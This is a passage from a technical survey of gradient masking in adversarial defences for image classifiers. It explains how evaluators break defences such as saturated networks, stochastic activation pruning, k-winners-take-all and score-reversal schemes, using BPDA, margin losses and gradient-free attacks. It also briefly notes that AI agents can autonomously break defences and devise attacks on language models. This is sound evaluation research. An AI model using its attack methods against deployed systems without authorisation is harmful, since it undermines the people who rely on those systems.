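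The random error in an average of n runs shrinks with the square root of n, so ten runs reduce it to about a third. So few runs can be enough because different random changes often leave the useful direction much the same, as Guesmi and Shafique (2025) explain in *DRIFT*. They measure how closely two gradients align by the squared cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the gradients lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Their defence trains a set of small image filters so that their gradients align as little as possible. They report better accuracy than rival defences even against attackers who use BPDA and EOT.

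Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over many runs, adds nothing against a fixed cap, threshold or slope reversal, because every run gives the same gradient. Adding noise to the image doesn't help when the gradients are all zero, since their average is also zero. The attacker would have to average changes in the score instead, because the score changes across a jump even when the gradients on both sides are zero.

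### Changing the loss

An attack can fail because of the loss the attacker chose. The usual loss is cross-entropy, J = −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. Its slope with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, which approaches zero as p approaches 1. Attacking the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, avoids this problem because the margin's slope is 1 for the first logit and −1 for the second, however certain the model is.

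The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed in 2020, also removes the effect of the logits' overall scale:

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For a cat image with logits of 9 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the others, the DLR loss is −5/8, or −0.625. Multiplying all the logits by ten would make the probabilities almost exactly 1 and 0 but leave the DLR loss unchanged. The attacker raises this loss, which becomes positive when the predicted label is wrong.

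Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, needed such a loss for models that had no defence. They trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. A hostile printer could try to print bubbles that look empty but count as votes. They ran 20 steps of PGD against ResNet-20, a standard image network, after training it on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles. Its gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 clear bubbles they tried, while the gradient of a simpler linear classifier was never zero.

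They traced the zeros to rounding. One picture had logits of 49.218 and −48.582, so the second probability was about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the smallest ordinary 32-bit number, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and the computer rounded it to zero. The first probability became exactly 1, so the slope of the loss and every gradient computed from it became zero. A similar picture with logits of 18.516 and −18.059 gave a usable gradient.

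The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so Mahmood and colleagues dropped its denominator, leaving the margin with its sign reversed. They ran the same attack, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with both losses. ResNet-20 had the following robust accuracy.

| Training pictures | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
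| Clear bubbles | Modified DLR | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and borderline bubbles | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and borderline bubbles | Modified DLR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both cross-entropy rows show the fourth sign, and accuracy in the third row rises with the budget. The new loss removes both problems. The second network turns out to have no robustness at any budget in the table, while the first still resists almost every attack at 16/255, even with usable gradients. A warning sign therefore shows that a test is unreliable, but only a better attack can show whether the model is weak.

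Changing the loss would not help against a cap or threshold inside the network, because the gradient would still have to pass through the flat stretch of that function to reach the pixels. A different loss does expose masking by a rule applied to the output, if the evaluator computes the loss from the logits before the rule alters them.

### Gradient-free search and standard suites

An evaluator who cannot find which part of a network is hiding the gradients can use attacks that don't need them. Square Attack can work even if a function inside the network is flat or discontinuous, as long as the attack's square-shaped changes to the input still affect the final scores. The Boundary Attack uses only the predicted label, so it works even when the scores are useless. Both need many more queries than a working gradient attack, and with too few queries they may also miss adversarial examples.

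AutoAttack combines both approaches. Two of its four attacks are self-adjusting versions of PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. According to *Auto-ART*, Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 defended models and measured lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points.

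The following table gives the likely result when an evaluator applies each check to a defended model.

| Check | Cap on the returned margin | Threshold in hidden units | Slope reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small finite differences | Agree with the gradient (both 0) | Disagree near the jump | Agree with the gradient (both −1) |
| BPDA | Restores the slope | Restores the slope | Restores the slope |
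| EOT | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| DLR loss on the original logits | Avoids the rule | Does not restore the slope | Avoids the rule |
| Square Attack | Stalls while the margin is above the cap | Can cross the jump | Follows the wrong direction |
| Label-only attack | Unaffected | Can cross the jump | Unaffected |

The last column shows how a defence can do well under AutoAttack without removing any adversarial examples. If AutoAttack receives only the altered scores, they mislead all four of its attacks. Running the attacks on the original logits, or adding a label-only attack, solves the problem.

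### Two defences that process the picture first

BPDA has made a large difference in some recent evaluations. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) studied systems that first fit a small network to a picture, using ten optimisation steps for each handwritten digit, and then classify the fitted parameters. An exact gradient has to pass back through all the fitting steps and tends to vanish.

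The model was 97.6% accurate on clean MNIST digits. At a budget of 32/256, PGD with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 80.3%. Versions of PGD that followed the gradient through only five steps at a time reduced it to about 70%, which was a warning sign because an approximate gradient should not beat an exact one. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44% and BPDA to 7.6%. Even at the much smaller budget of 4/256, BPDA reduced accuracy to 9.5%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes, while every other attack left it above 93%.

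Shor and colleagues had suggested that the fitting process removes the adversarial disturbance before it reaches the classifier. The BPDA results are hard to reconcile with that explanation, and Shor and colleagues conclude that the robustness came mainly from hidden gradients. Their BPDA attack used the identity function as a substitute, which is crude because the classifier does not read pixels. But any misclassified picture within the budget counts against the defence, however the attacker found it. BPDA was also not always the strongest attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, accuracy at 32/256 was 15.9% under BPDA and 5% under AutoAttack. An evaluator should therefore count a picture as safe only if every attack fails on it.

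*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct a picture before passing it to a standard classifier. Compression may discard the attacker's small changes along with other fine detail. Some of the compression models, such as Hyperprior, reproduce the original as closely as they can. Others, such as HiFiC and CRDR (at its high-realism setting), invent plausible detail to make the result look realistic. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 after ten steps.

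| Attack | Hyperprior | HiFiC | CRDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73% | 61.53% | 61.72% |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76% | 59.52% | 59.80% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 78.84% | 11.83% | 35.88% |
| BPDA with the identity function | 10.94% | 44.65% | 56.36% |
| BPDA with a trained imitation | 0.98% | 24.04% | 47.62% |

Hyperprior appears to resist attacks that use its exact gradient, but an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists does better than one who has all its parameters. The last attack in the table used a second network trained to imitate the compression, and it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Räber and colleagues also ran a simple control that other evaluators could copy, replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers for 400 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 79.22%, against 78.92% with the real gradient, so the real gradient was about as useful to the attacker as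 random numbers.

The realistic models did not collapse in this way. Exact gradients were more effective against them than either form of BPDA, as expected without masking. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism makes pictures harder to attack and that masking does not explain this. They also argue that masking does not depend on the budget, so a model that fails at large budgets is probably genuinely robust at small ones.

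This last argument is weaker than the comparison of attacks. In the earlier example of the capped margin, a small budget keeps the attacker inside the flat region, while a larger one lets some random starts land outside it. Accuracy would then fall as the budget grows, even though the gradient at the starting point was masked all along. Two other results are reasons for caution. In a test on 5,000 pictures, CRDR's accuracy at 4/255 fell from 36.10% after ten steps to 19.22% after 400, so ten steps were too few. When Räber and colleagues placed CRDR in front of 11 of the most robust models from RobustBench, it lowered accuracy in every case.

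### A score that needs no attack

Since attacks can fail for so many reasons, some researchers have tried to measure robustness without them. The CLEVER score mentioned earlier, which comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), relies on a simple fact. If the margin is L and cannot fall faster than a certain slope, an attacker has to move at least L divided by that slope. To estimate the steepest slope, the method

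1. picks random points within a radius R of the picture, in batches;
2. computes the size of the margin's gradient at each point and keeps the largest in each batch;
3. fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima and reads off their upper limit;
4. returns L divided by this limit, or R if that is smaller.

In the undefended two-coordinate example, the margin is 0.2 and falls by 2 for each unit that both coordinates move in the worst direction, so the score is 0.2/2 = 0.1, which is the correct distance.

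With Goodfellow's staircase in front of the network, CLEVER estimates a slope of zero and so gives its highest possible score, R. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow also considers replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's conditions, but if the ramps are narrow enough, random points will almost never land on one. He also points out that CLEVER gives no warning when masking has produced a high score.

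Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that evaluators can use BPDA to compute the score. They tested an ImageNet network with two steps that mask gradients: reducing each colour from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. For the most likely wrong class, the masking steps no longer raised the average score, which was 0.142 without either step, 0.102 with fewer colours and 0.115 with JPEG.

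The reply works when the evaluator knows which part of the model masks the gradient and has a suitable substitute for it. It does not help when the cause is unknown, as it was at first with the ballot classifiers. It also does not make the estimate a guarantee. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that exact verification was possible only for small networks at the time, which is why they wanted an estimate.

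### What the checks can miss

A model can pass all these checks and still be easy to fool, because they test whether an attack is working rather than how well the model resists it. Athalye and colleagues found no masked gradients in one defence, a variant of adversarial training, but its accuracy was only 15% at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for ordinary adversarial training.

They can also miss a poor attack. After ten steps, CRDR showed none of the obvious signs. Exact gradients worked best, and accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew, but the attack found far fewer adversarial examples than a longer run did. An attack can also maximise the wrong loss. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss inconsistent if raising it does not reliably bring the attacker closer to a wrong label. Even if the attack finds the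 highest value of such a loss, the picture may still be classified correctly, with nothing wrong with the gradients.

They examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but many had reused an attack designed for some earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, and in most cases brought it down to that of a model without the defence. They needed no new techniques. Their attacks were simpler than the developers' own, and they built them by following a few principles:

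- attack the whole defence when gradients can pass through it, including any processing of the picture;
- find the one or two components that the defence depends on, and concentrate on those;
- choose a loss that is easy to follow and rises only when the attack is getting closer to success;
- try different search methods, including score-based and label-only attacks on models whose parameters are available;
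- if the defence includes adversarial training, check that the attack used in training was strong.

No single attack would have worked on all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. This still seems right for a fixed suite of attacks such as AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. The *Auto-ART* software, released in 2026, screens models for masked gradients before it runs the attacks that need more compute. Of the configurations it flagged, 92% did have masked gradients. This means 8% of the flags were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many masked models the screening missed.

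AI agents are a more serious challenge to the conclusion, because they can read a defence's description and code and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. The best agents initially broke 21% of the real implementations and 75% of the exercises. In the conference version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Research code is often messy and poorly documented, which explains at least part of the gap between the two sets.

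*Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a collection of logs from the benchmark, covers older models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so current agents would probably score considerably higher. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Developers can therefore have an agent attack a new defence before they publish it. They can easily confirm a successful attack by running the defended model on the altered pictures, but if the attack fails, as with any failed attack, a stronger one might still succeed.

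## What happened when defences clipped or thresholded hidden activations?

Between 2017 and 2019, five research groups published defences that cap, zero or otherwise restrict a network's hidden activations, and each group reported better resistance to attack. In the table below, "broken" means a later attack removed nearly all of the reported gain.

| Defence | What happens to the activations | Outcome |
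|---|---|---|
| Saturated network (2017) | Training pushes them to where the activation function is flat | Broken, in a re-created version |
| Bounded ReLU (2017) | A cap limits them to 1 | Small residual gain |
| Stochastic activation pruning (2018) | A random selection, mostly small ones, becomes zero | Broken |
| JumpReLU (2019) | All those up to a threshold become zero | No strong adaptive attack in the original tests |
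| k-winners-take-all (2019) | All but the largest in each layer become zero | Broken |

### Saturated networks

A unit is saturated when its activation function is flat around its input, so a small change in the input barely changes the output. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to work in this state. They started from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial inputs work because many tiny changes add up in a long weighted sum. They argued that biological neurons mostly avoid such sums because parts of a neuron's branches act like switches, and only some 10 to 100 inputs can add up in a simple way.

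Their method adds a penalty to the training loss for every unit that is not saturated, meaning not on a flat part of its activation function. A ReLU is flat below zero, so its penalty is max(0, z), where z is the unit's input, and this pushes activations towards zero. They also used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Its penalty is the function's slope. The networks were trained without adversarial examples. Accuracy on handwritten digits under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was as follows:

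| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| With FGSM examples | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
| Saturated | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks meant to make a network predict a particular wrong digit. These usually fooled an ordinary network within ten steps. In several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, they could not fool the saturated network, even when they ran one attack for 30 million steps. As they describe it, this attack could change the picture without limit, so its failure is a warning sign of a masked gradient.

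Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They did not have the original code, so they trained their own saturated networks, which resisted FGSM as well as the originals did. In the sigmoid version, more than 98% of the gradient values were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every gradient value was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. On the few images with a nonzero gradient, FGSM succeeded 62% of the time.

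The zeros can come from rounding. The slope of a sigmoid is its output times one minus its output. For an input of 20, the output is about 0.999999998, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to exactly 1, and the slope becomes 1 × 0 = 0. If the attacker divides the input by ten, the output is 0.88 and the slope is 0.105. Brendel and Bethge's attack uses this:

1. make a copy of the network in which every sigmoid receives a scaled-down input;
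2. compute the gradient on the copy;
3. take an ordinary FGSM step;
4. submit the altered picture to the original saturated network.

This cut the sigmoid network's accuracy from 96.6% to 1.7%, below the 2.5% that an ordinarily trained network scored under FGSM. In the ReLU network the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down the last layer instead, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They acknowledged that the original networks might differ from theirs, so their reply shows only that the original tests could not distinguish robustness from rounding, and that networks trained by the same recipe had almost no robustness.

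Nayebi and Ganguli had one argument that does not depend on gradients. Saturated networks have a few very large weights and many near zero. For a linear classifier that compares a picture with two unrelated prototypes, w₁ and w₂, the smallest budget that changes the label of the picture w₁ is

ε = ‖w₁‖₂² / ‖w₂ − w₁‖₁

where the numerator is the sum of the squares of w₁'s entries and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two prototypes. Concentrating the weights in a few entries makes the denominator small relative to the numerator. In simulations with weights drawn from a saturated network, this budget rose by as much as 300% relative to the picture's average intensity. But the picture in this calculation is the weight vector itself, so changing the weights also changes the picture. Real test pictures stay the same when a network's weights change, and the calculation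 does not show how much they would gain.

### The bounded ReLU

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat capped activations at 1 to stop small disturbances from building up through the layers. They usually combined the cap with noise training, in which the network also learns from ten noisy copies of each picture. They expected that an attacker would then need to make changes large enough for people to see.

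Zantedeschi and colleagues got mixed results from capping activations. On handwritten digits at ε = 0.1, the cap raised a plain convolutional network's accuracy under FGSM from 73.88% to 87.74%, but it lowered the accuracy of a network with shortcut connections between layers from 61.88% to 58.51%. They used only the plain network in their remaining experiments. When they transferred FGSM examples from another network to CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with noise, accuracy was 59.96% without the cap and 55.65% with it. They also ran stronger iterative attacks, but only as transfers from an undefended network, so none of the stronger attacks used the defended network's own gradients.

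Carlini and Wagner (2017) ran that test in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It minimises the squared size of the change plus a constant times a loss that reaches zero once the chosen class scores highest, and it searches for the best constant. They could not obtain the defence's code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description. Without any adaptation to the defence, the attack succeeded on all of the first 1,000 test pictures. The table gives the average size of the change (ℓ2 norm).

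| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Cap | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Cap and noise training | 2.58 | 0.67 |

The cap alone increased the change needed to fool the network by about 5% on digits and 4% on CIFAR-10. Adding the cap to noise training slightly reduced the change needed on digits and hardly affected it on CIFAR-10. The altered images were no easier to spot than those made for an undefended network.

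An ordinary gradient attack worked every time, so this cap did not hide the gradient much. It had little effect on how far away the adversarial examples were, and even the 4–5% gain is uncertain because a better attack might find nearer ones. Erichson and colleagues, who later developed JumpReLU, report that the bounded ReLU performed poorly in their preliminary tests. The part of the original claim that still holds is mostly the benefit of noise training, which moved adversarial examples about 30% further away on digits and 18% on CIFAR-10.

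### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a game, in which each side generally does best by making some of its choices at random. Their rule works on a network that is already trained. In each layer, the defender

1. divides the size of each activation by the total for the layer, which gives its probability p;
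2. draws r activations with these probabilities, allowing repeats;
3. sets to zero every activation that never came up;
4. divides each of the others by its chance of coming up at least once, 1 − (1 − p)^r.

Suppose a layer has activations of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and r = 4. The 5 survives 94% of the time and becomes 5.33 when it does. Each 1 survives only 34% of the time but then becomes 2.91, so its average over many runs is still 1. This resembles a threshold, except that the removed activations vary between runs.

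Dhillon and colleagues tested the rule on a CIFAR-10 classifier, setting r equal to the number of units in each layer. Clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 83.3%. They then ran an attack that changed each colour value by one brightness level per iteration, averaging ten gradients each time to allow for the randomness. They also tried adversarial examples they had made on the undefended network.

| Budget | Undefended network | Pruned network, own gradients | Pruned network, transferred examples |
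|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2/255 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4/255 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

The transferred examples did more damage than the direct attack at every budget, which is one of the standard signs of a masked gradient. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise and computing time involved in attacking a random network. A single gradient for 512 pictures took about 20 seconds on eight graphics processors, so averaging 1,000 of them would have taken about six hours. At a budget of 4/255, the attack also had only four steps, and even the undefended network kept 31.0% accuracy.

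In the same year, Athalye and colleagues reported reducing the defence's accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. Their conclusion was right, but they had implemented the defence incorrectly. Guneet Dhillon, who had helped develop the defence, and Nicholas Carlini, who had written the attack code, described the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). The defence should average its output over many runs before choosing a label, but Carlini's version used a single run. That made clean accuracy too low, so he compensated by doubling r. In the example above, going from four draws to eight raises each small activation's chance of survival from 34% to 57%, so the version he attacked removed far fewer activations than the real defence.

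The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct version of the defence, which averaged 100 runs. Even after more than 10,000 steps, the attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore looked for signs of masking and found that adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time. This led them to a form of BPDA that reduced accuracy to 0.1%. They ran the picture through the real defence, with activations dropping out, but computed the gradient as if none had.

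The undefended network is a good substitute here because the rule's last step leaves each activation's average unchanged. Unlike a transfer attack, which uses only the undefended network, this attack checks the real defence at every step and can adjust. Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often weakens attacks unless the attacker applies it carefully.

For two years, the published evidence against this defence was an attack that did not work on it. Carlini and Dhillon say that the need for a different r should have alerted Carlini, and that they found the mistake only because both groups had released their code. Replications need the same scrutiny as the original claims, because a flawed test can miss a defence's failure or lead researchers to a correct verdict for the wrong reason.

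### JumpReLU

JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero because its developers expected these weak activations to carry much of the adversarial disturbance. The threshold was 1.0 for a small digit classifier and 0.07 for a WideResNet, a much larger CIFAR-10 network.

Erichson and colleagues attacked the defended networks with full access to their gradients. They ran PGD for seven steps on CIFAR-10. They also used DeepFool, which treats the network as linear near the current picture, steps to where the decision boundary would then be, and repeats. Finally, they used a trust-region attack with up to 1,000 steps as an equivalent of Carlini and Wagner's attack that needs less computation. The last two columns of this table give the average change that fooled the WideResNet, as a percentage of the picture's size.

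| WideResNet | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | DeepFool (ℓ∞) | Trust-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 94.31% | 0.37% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| JumpReLU | 92.58% | 0.95% | 14.3% | 1.9% |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 93.72% | 60.43% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| JumpReLU, adversarially trained | 93.01% | 67.89% | 44.4% | 6.1% |

The DeepFool column suggests a tenfold gain for the ordinary network, but the trust-region attack fooled the same network with a change only about 1.5 times as large as before. The smaller gain is the better measure of robustness. DeepFool probably overshoots on this network because it assumes that the slope at the current picture continues to the boundary, while a threshold makes the function jump along the way. Erichson and colleagues acknowledge that the trust-region attack is stronger, but their summary of the results emphasises DeepFool, for which they report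 gains of three to seven times on CIFAR-10.

JumpReLU's threshold alone left the WideResNet with less than 1% accuracy under PGD, but it raised the adversarially trained version's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Some of that gain may disappear in a longer attack, because Erichson and colleagues' plots show that PGD needs more steps to reach the same success rate against JumpReLU.

They also tested adversarial examples made on networks with one threshold against networks with another. Examples from low-threshold networks fooled high-threshold networks, but not vice versa. They point out that a defender could exploit this by computing gradients with a high threshold and predictions with a low one, though they call this setup somewhat pathological. The asymmetry could arise because higher thresholds produce less useful gradients, but it doesn't prove masking, since the threshold also changes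 which inputs the network misclassifies.

A version that picked its threshold at random for each run appeared stronger. The trust-region attack fooled the adversarially trained WideResNet on only about 71% of the pictures, and needed an average change of 18.1%. The history of activation pruning is a reason not to rely on such figures unless the attacker has adapted to the randomness.

All of these attacks follow gradients, and the developers report no attack that replaces the jump with a smooth function or works from scores or labels alone. The obvious one to try is the attack that broke activation pruning, keeping the threshold on the forward pass and using an ordinary ReLU on the backward pass. The original evidence therefore doesn't settle whether JumpReLU is an effective defence. In those tests, it increased the change that the trust-region attack needed by 19% to 46%, depending on the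 network. This is a more modest claim than its developers made, and a stronger attack could shrink that increase.

### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient. They thought an accurate classifier would always have adversarial examples, so they tried to make those examples hard to find rather than eliminate them.

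Their rule keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero, with k usually a tenth or a fifth of the layer. Unlike JumpReLU's threshold, the cut-off depends on the other activations. If a layer has activations of 5, 3.01, 3.00 and 1, and k = 2, the output is 5, 3.01, 0, 0. If a tiny change in the picture raises the third activation to 3.02, the output becomes 5, 0, 3.02, 0. The next layer multiplies the 3.02 by a different set of weights, so its ranking may change too, and the disruption grows from layer to layer.

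Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer with random weights, the wider the layer, the smaller the change needed to alter the set of winners. They argued that training still works because a small change in the weights alters the winners for only a few training pictures at a time. They also predicted that BPDA would fail, because they knew of no smooth substitute for the rule and any substitute would add errors at every layer.

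They compared ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and reported the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked the released code at 8/255, almost the same budget.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Original attacks | Tramèr and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarially trained | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
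| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Xiao and colleagues checked for masking by transferring examples from other networks, including separately trained copies of the target. The transferred examples did less damage than direct attacks, so the usual sign of masking was absent. Tramèr and colleagues replied that this check is weak. Two networks with the same design can have very different internal representations if they start training from different random weights, and even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The original tests included no score-based or label-only attacks, and the gradient attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps.

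Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction. Within a change of 0.1%, the margin repeatedly stayed roughly constant over a tiny distance and then jumped to a new value. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the next one.

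Tramèr and colleagues' final attack estimates the overall trend across the plateaus. At each of 100 steps, it estimates the average slope around the current picture from 20,000 random changes with a typical size of 8/255. A full run on one picture takes a lot of computation, with two million random changes in total, but it needs no smooth substitute for the rule. Xiao and colleagues' prediction about BPDA may have been correct. Tramèr and colleagues left the search for a suitable substitute as an exercise for the reader.

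The last row of the table is the most damaging result, because it shows that the rule removed protection the network would otherwise have had. An ordinary ReLU network with the same kind of adversarial training kept 43.6% accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests, while the network with the rule kept almost none. If the gradients are useless, the attack used in adversarial training finds few inputs that fool the network, so the network has little to learn from.

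### A steeper ReLU

Symptoms of gradient masking can also appear when a defence does not clip activations. Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, trained small classifiers with a standard ReLU and then multiplied its output by a constant α at test time, giving α·max(0, z). With α at 10 or 100, FGSM did not reduce the accuracy of a digit classifier that was about 98% accurate on clean images. PGD and other variants of FGSM also became much less effective, but DeepFool and a one-step attack called StepLL worked as well as before. When Borji ran 25 attacks from a public library, the defence helped against only a few, mainly FGSM and its relatives, and it made one attack much more effective.

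Borji first suggested that a steeper slope strengthens the features that matter for the right answer. He then offered exploding gradients as an alternative, "and perhaps more plausible", explanation. To test this alternative, he trained a second network to reproduce the first network's logits, then attacked the first with adversarial examples made on the second. Accuracy fell severely but stayed higher than under direct attacks on the original models. Some of that difference is expected with a transfer attack.

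A more specific cause may be that changing the slope of a ReLU mainly rescales the logits. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If a network has three such layers and no added constants, a slope of α in each multiplies every logit by α³. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network has the same adversarial examples. Real layers do add constants, so some labels may change.

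With α = 10, the cat picture's logits of 9 for "cat" and 4 for "dog" become 9,000 and 4,000, and the computer rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss for the correct class is then zero, as in Brendel and Bethge's saturated ReLU network. A large gradient alone would not stop FGSM, which uses only the gradient's signs.

This would also explain why some attacks still worked. An attacker who tries to raise the probability of "dog" uses the loss for that class, whose slope is close to −1 when the probability of "dog" is near zero. StepLL does this for the least likely class. DeepFool uses differences between logits, which bypasses the saturated softmax. Borji found it strange that exploding gradients did not stop targeted attacks, and a loss that is flat only for the correct class would explain why they still worked. An evaluator could check this by running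 PGD on the margin instead of the usual loss.

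## Can reversing the slope of the output scores mislead an attacker?

Chen and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), misleads score-based attackers by often reporting a higher margin when the true margin has fallen. Users need scores that reflect the model's certainty, so AAA can't reverse the margin over its whole range. Instead, it divides the range into short intervals and reverses the trend inside each one.

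### How AAA changes the scores

For each query, the service

1. computes the margin L between the predicted class and the runner-up;
2. finds the interval of length τ that contains L, and its midpoint A = (⌊L/τ⌋ + ½)·τ;
3. works out a target margin D(L) from L and A;
4. works out a target confidence by dividing all the logits by a constant and applying the softmax;
5. adjusts the logits over 100 rounds to bring their margin and confidence close to the two targets, and returns the result.

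There are two formulas for the target margin:

- Linear: D(L) = A − α(L − A), with α = 1.
- Sine: D(L) = L − ατ·sin(π(1 − 2(L − A)/τ)), with α = 0.7.

The linear version reflects the margin about the midpoint of its interval, which gives the slope-reversal rule from the first section. The sine formula simplifies to L + 0.7τ·sin(2πL/τ), which is the true margin plus a wave that repeats every τ. With τ = 6, the reported margin falls as the true margin rises from about 1.7 to 4.3, and does the same at the corresponding points in later intervals. Elsewhere the two move in the same direction, and the reported margin never jumps. The factor of 0.7 is close to the maximum of about 0.73, above which the lowest target in the first interval would be negative and imply a different label.

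Steps 4 and 5 are meant to give users well-calibrated confidence scores. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the predictions to which it gives 80% confidence. Chen and colleagues use held-out pictures to choose the constant in step 4 that gives the best calibration. On CIFAR-10, the linear version reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%. Dashtbani and colleagues found that the sine version reduced the gap from 2.68% to 2.20% on another network. The 100 rounds of adjustment raised the time per picture from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds.

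The two targets can conflict, however. When the true margin between the top two logits is 5.8, the linear version aims for a margin of 0.2. In a ten-class model, a margin of 5.8 means a confidence of at least 97%, but a margin of 0.2 allows at most 55%, so step 5 has to compromise. Javeri and colleagues measured how far the sine version changed the returned probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by adding up the absolute changes across all classes. The average total was 0.28 and the largest was 1.60, out of a possible 2. Some users can therefore receive badly distorted scores even when calibration improves on average.

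Suppose a picture has a true margin of 8 and an attacker tries seven altered versions of it, one after another. For simplicity, the attacker tries the same seven against both versions of AAA, with τ = 6 and no calibration adjustment.

| Query | True margin | Linear version reports | Attacker's decision | Sine version reports | Attacker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 10 | – | 11.6 | – |
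| 1 | 7 | 11 | Discard | 10.6 | Keep |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | Keep | 9.0 | Keep |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Keep | 1.4 | Keep |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Discard | 3.0 | Discard |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.7 | Discard | 0.2 | Keep |
| 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | Keep | 4.9 | Discard |
| 7 | 1 | 5 | Discard | 4.6 | Discard |

Without a defence, the attacker would finish with the last picture, whose margin is 1. Instead, the attacker gets stuck at a margin of 5.8 with the linear version and 4.3 with the sine version. Under the linear version, the attacker will now keep only pictures with a margin between 5.8 and 6, or pictures that the model misclassifies. Under the sine version, the true margin would have to drop from 4.3 to below 0.04 in a single step for the attacker to escape. Longer intervals make escape harder, but they also distort the scores more.

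### Results against ordinary attacks

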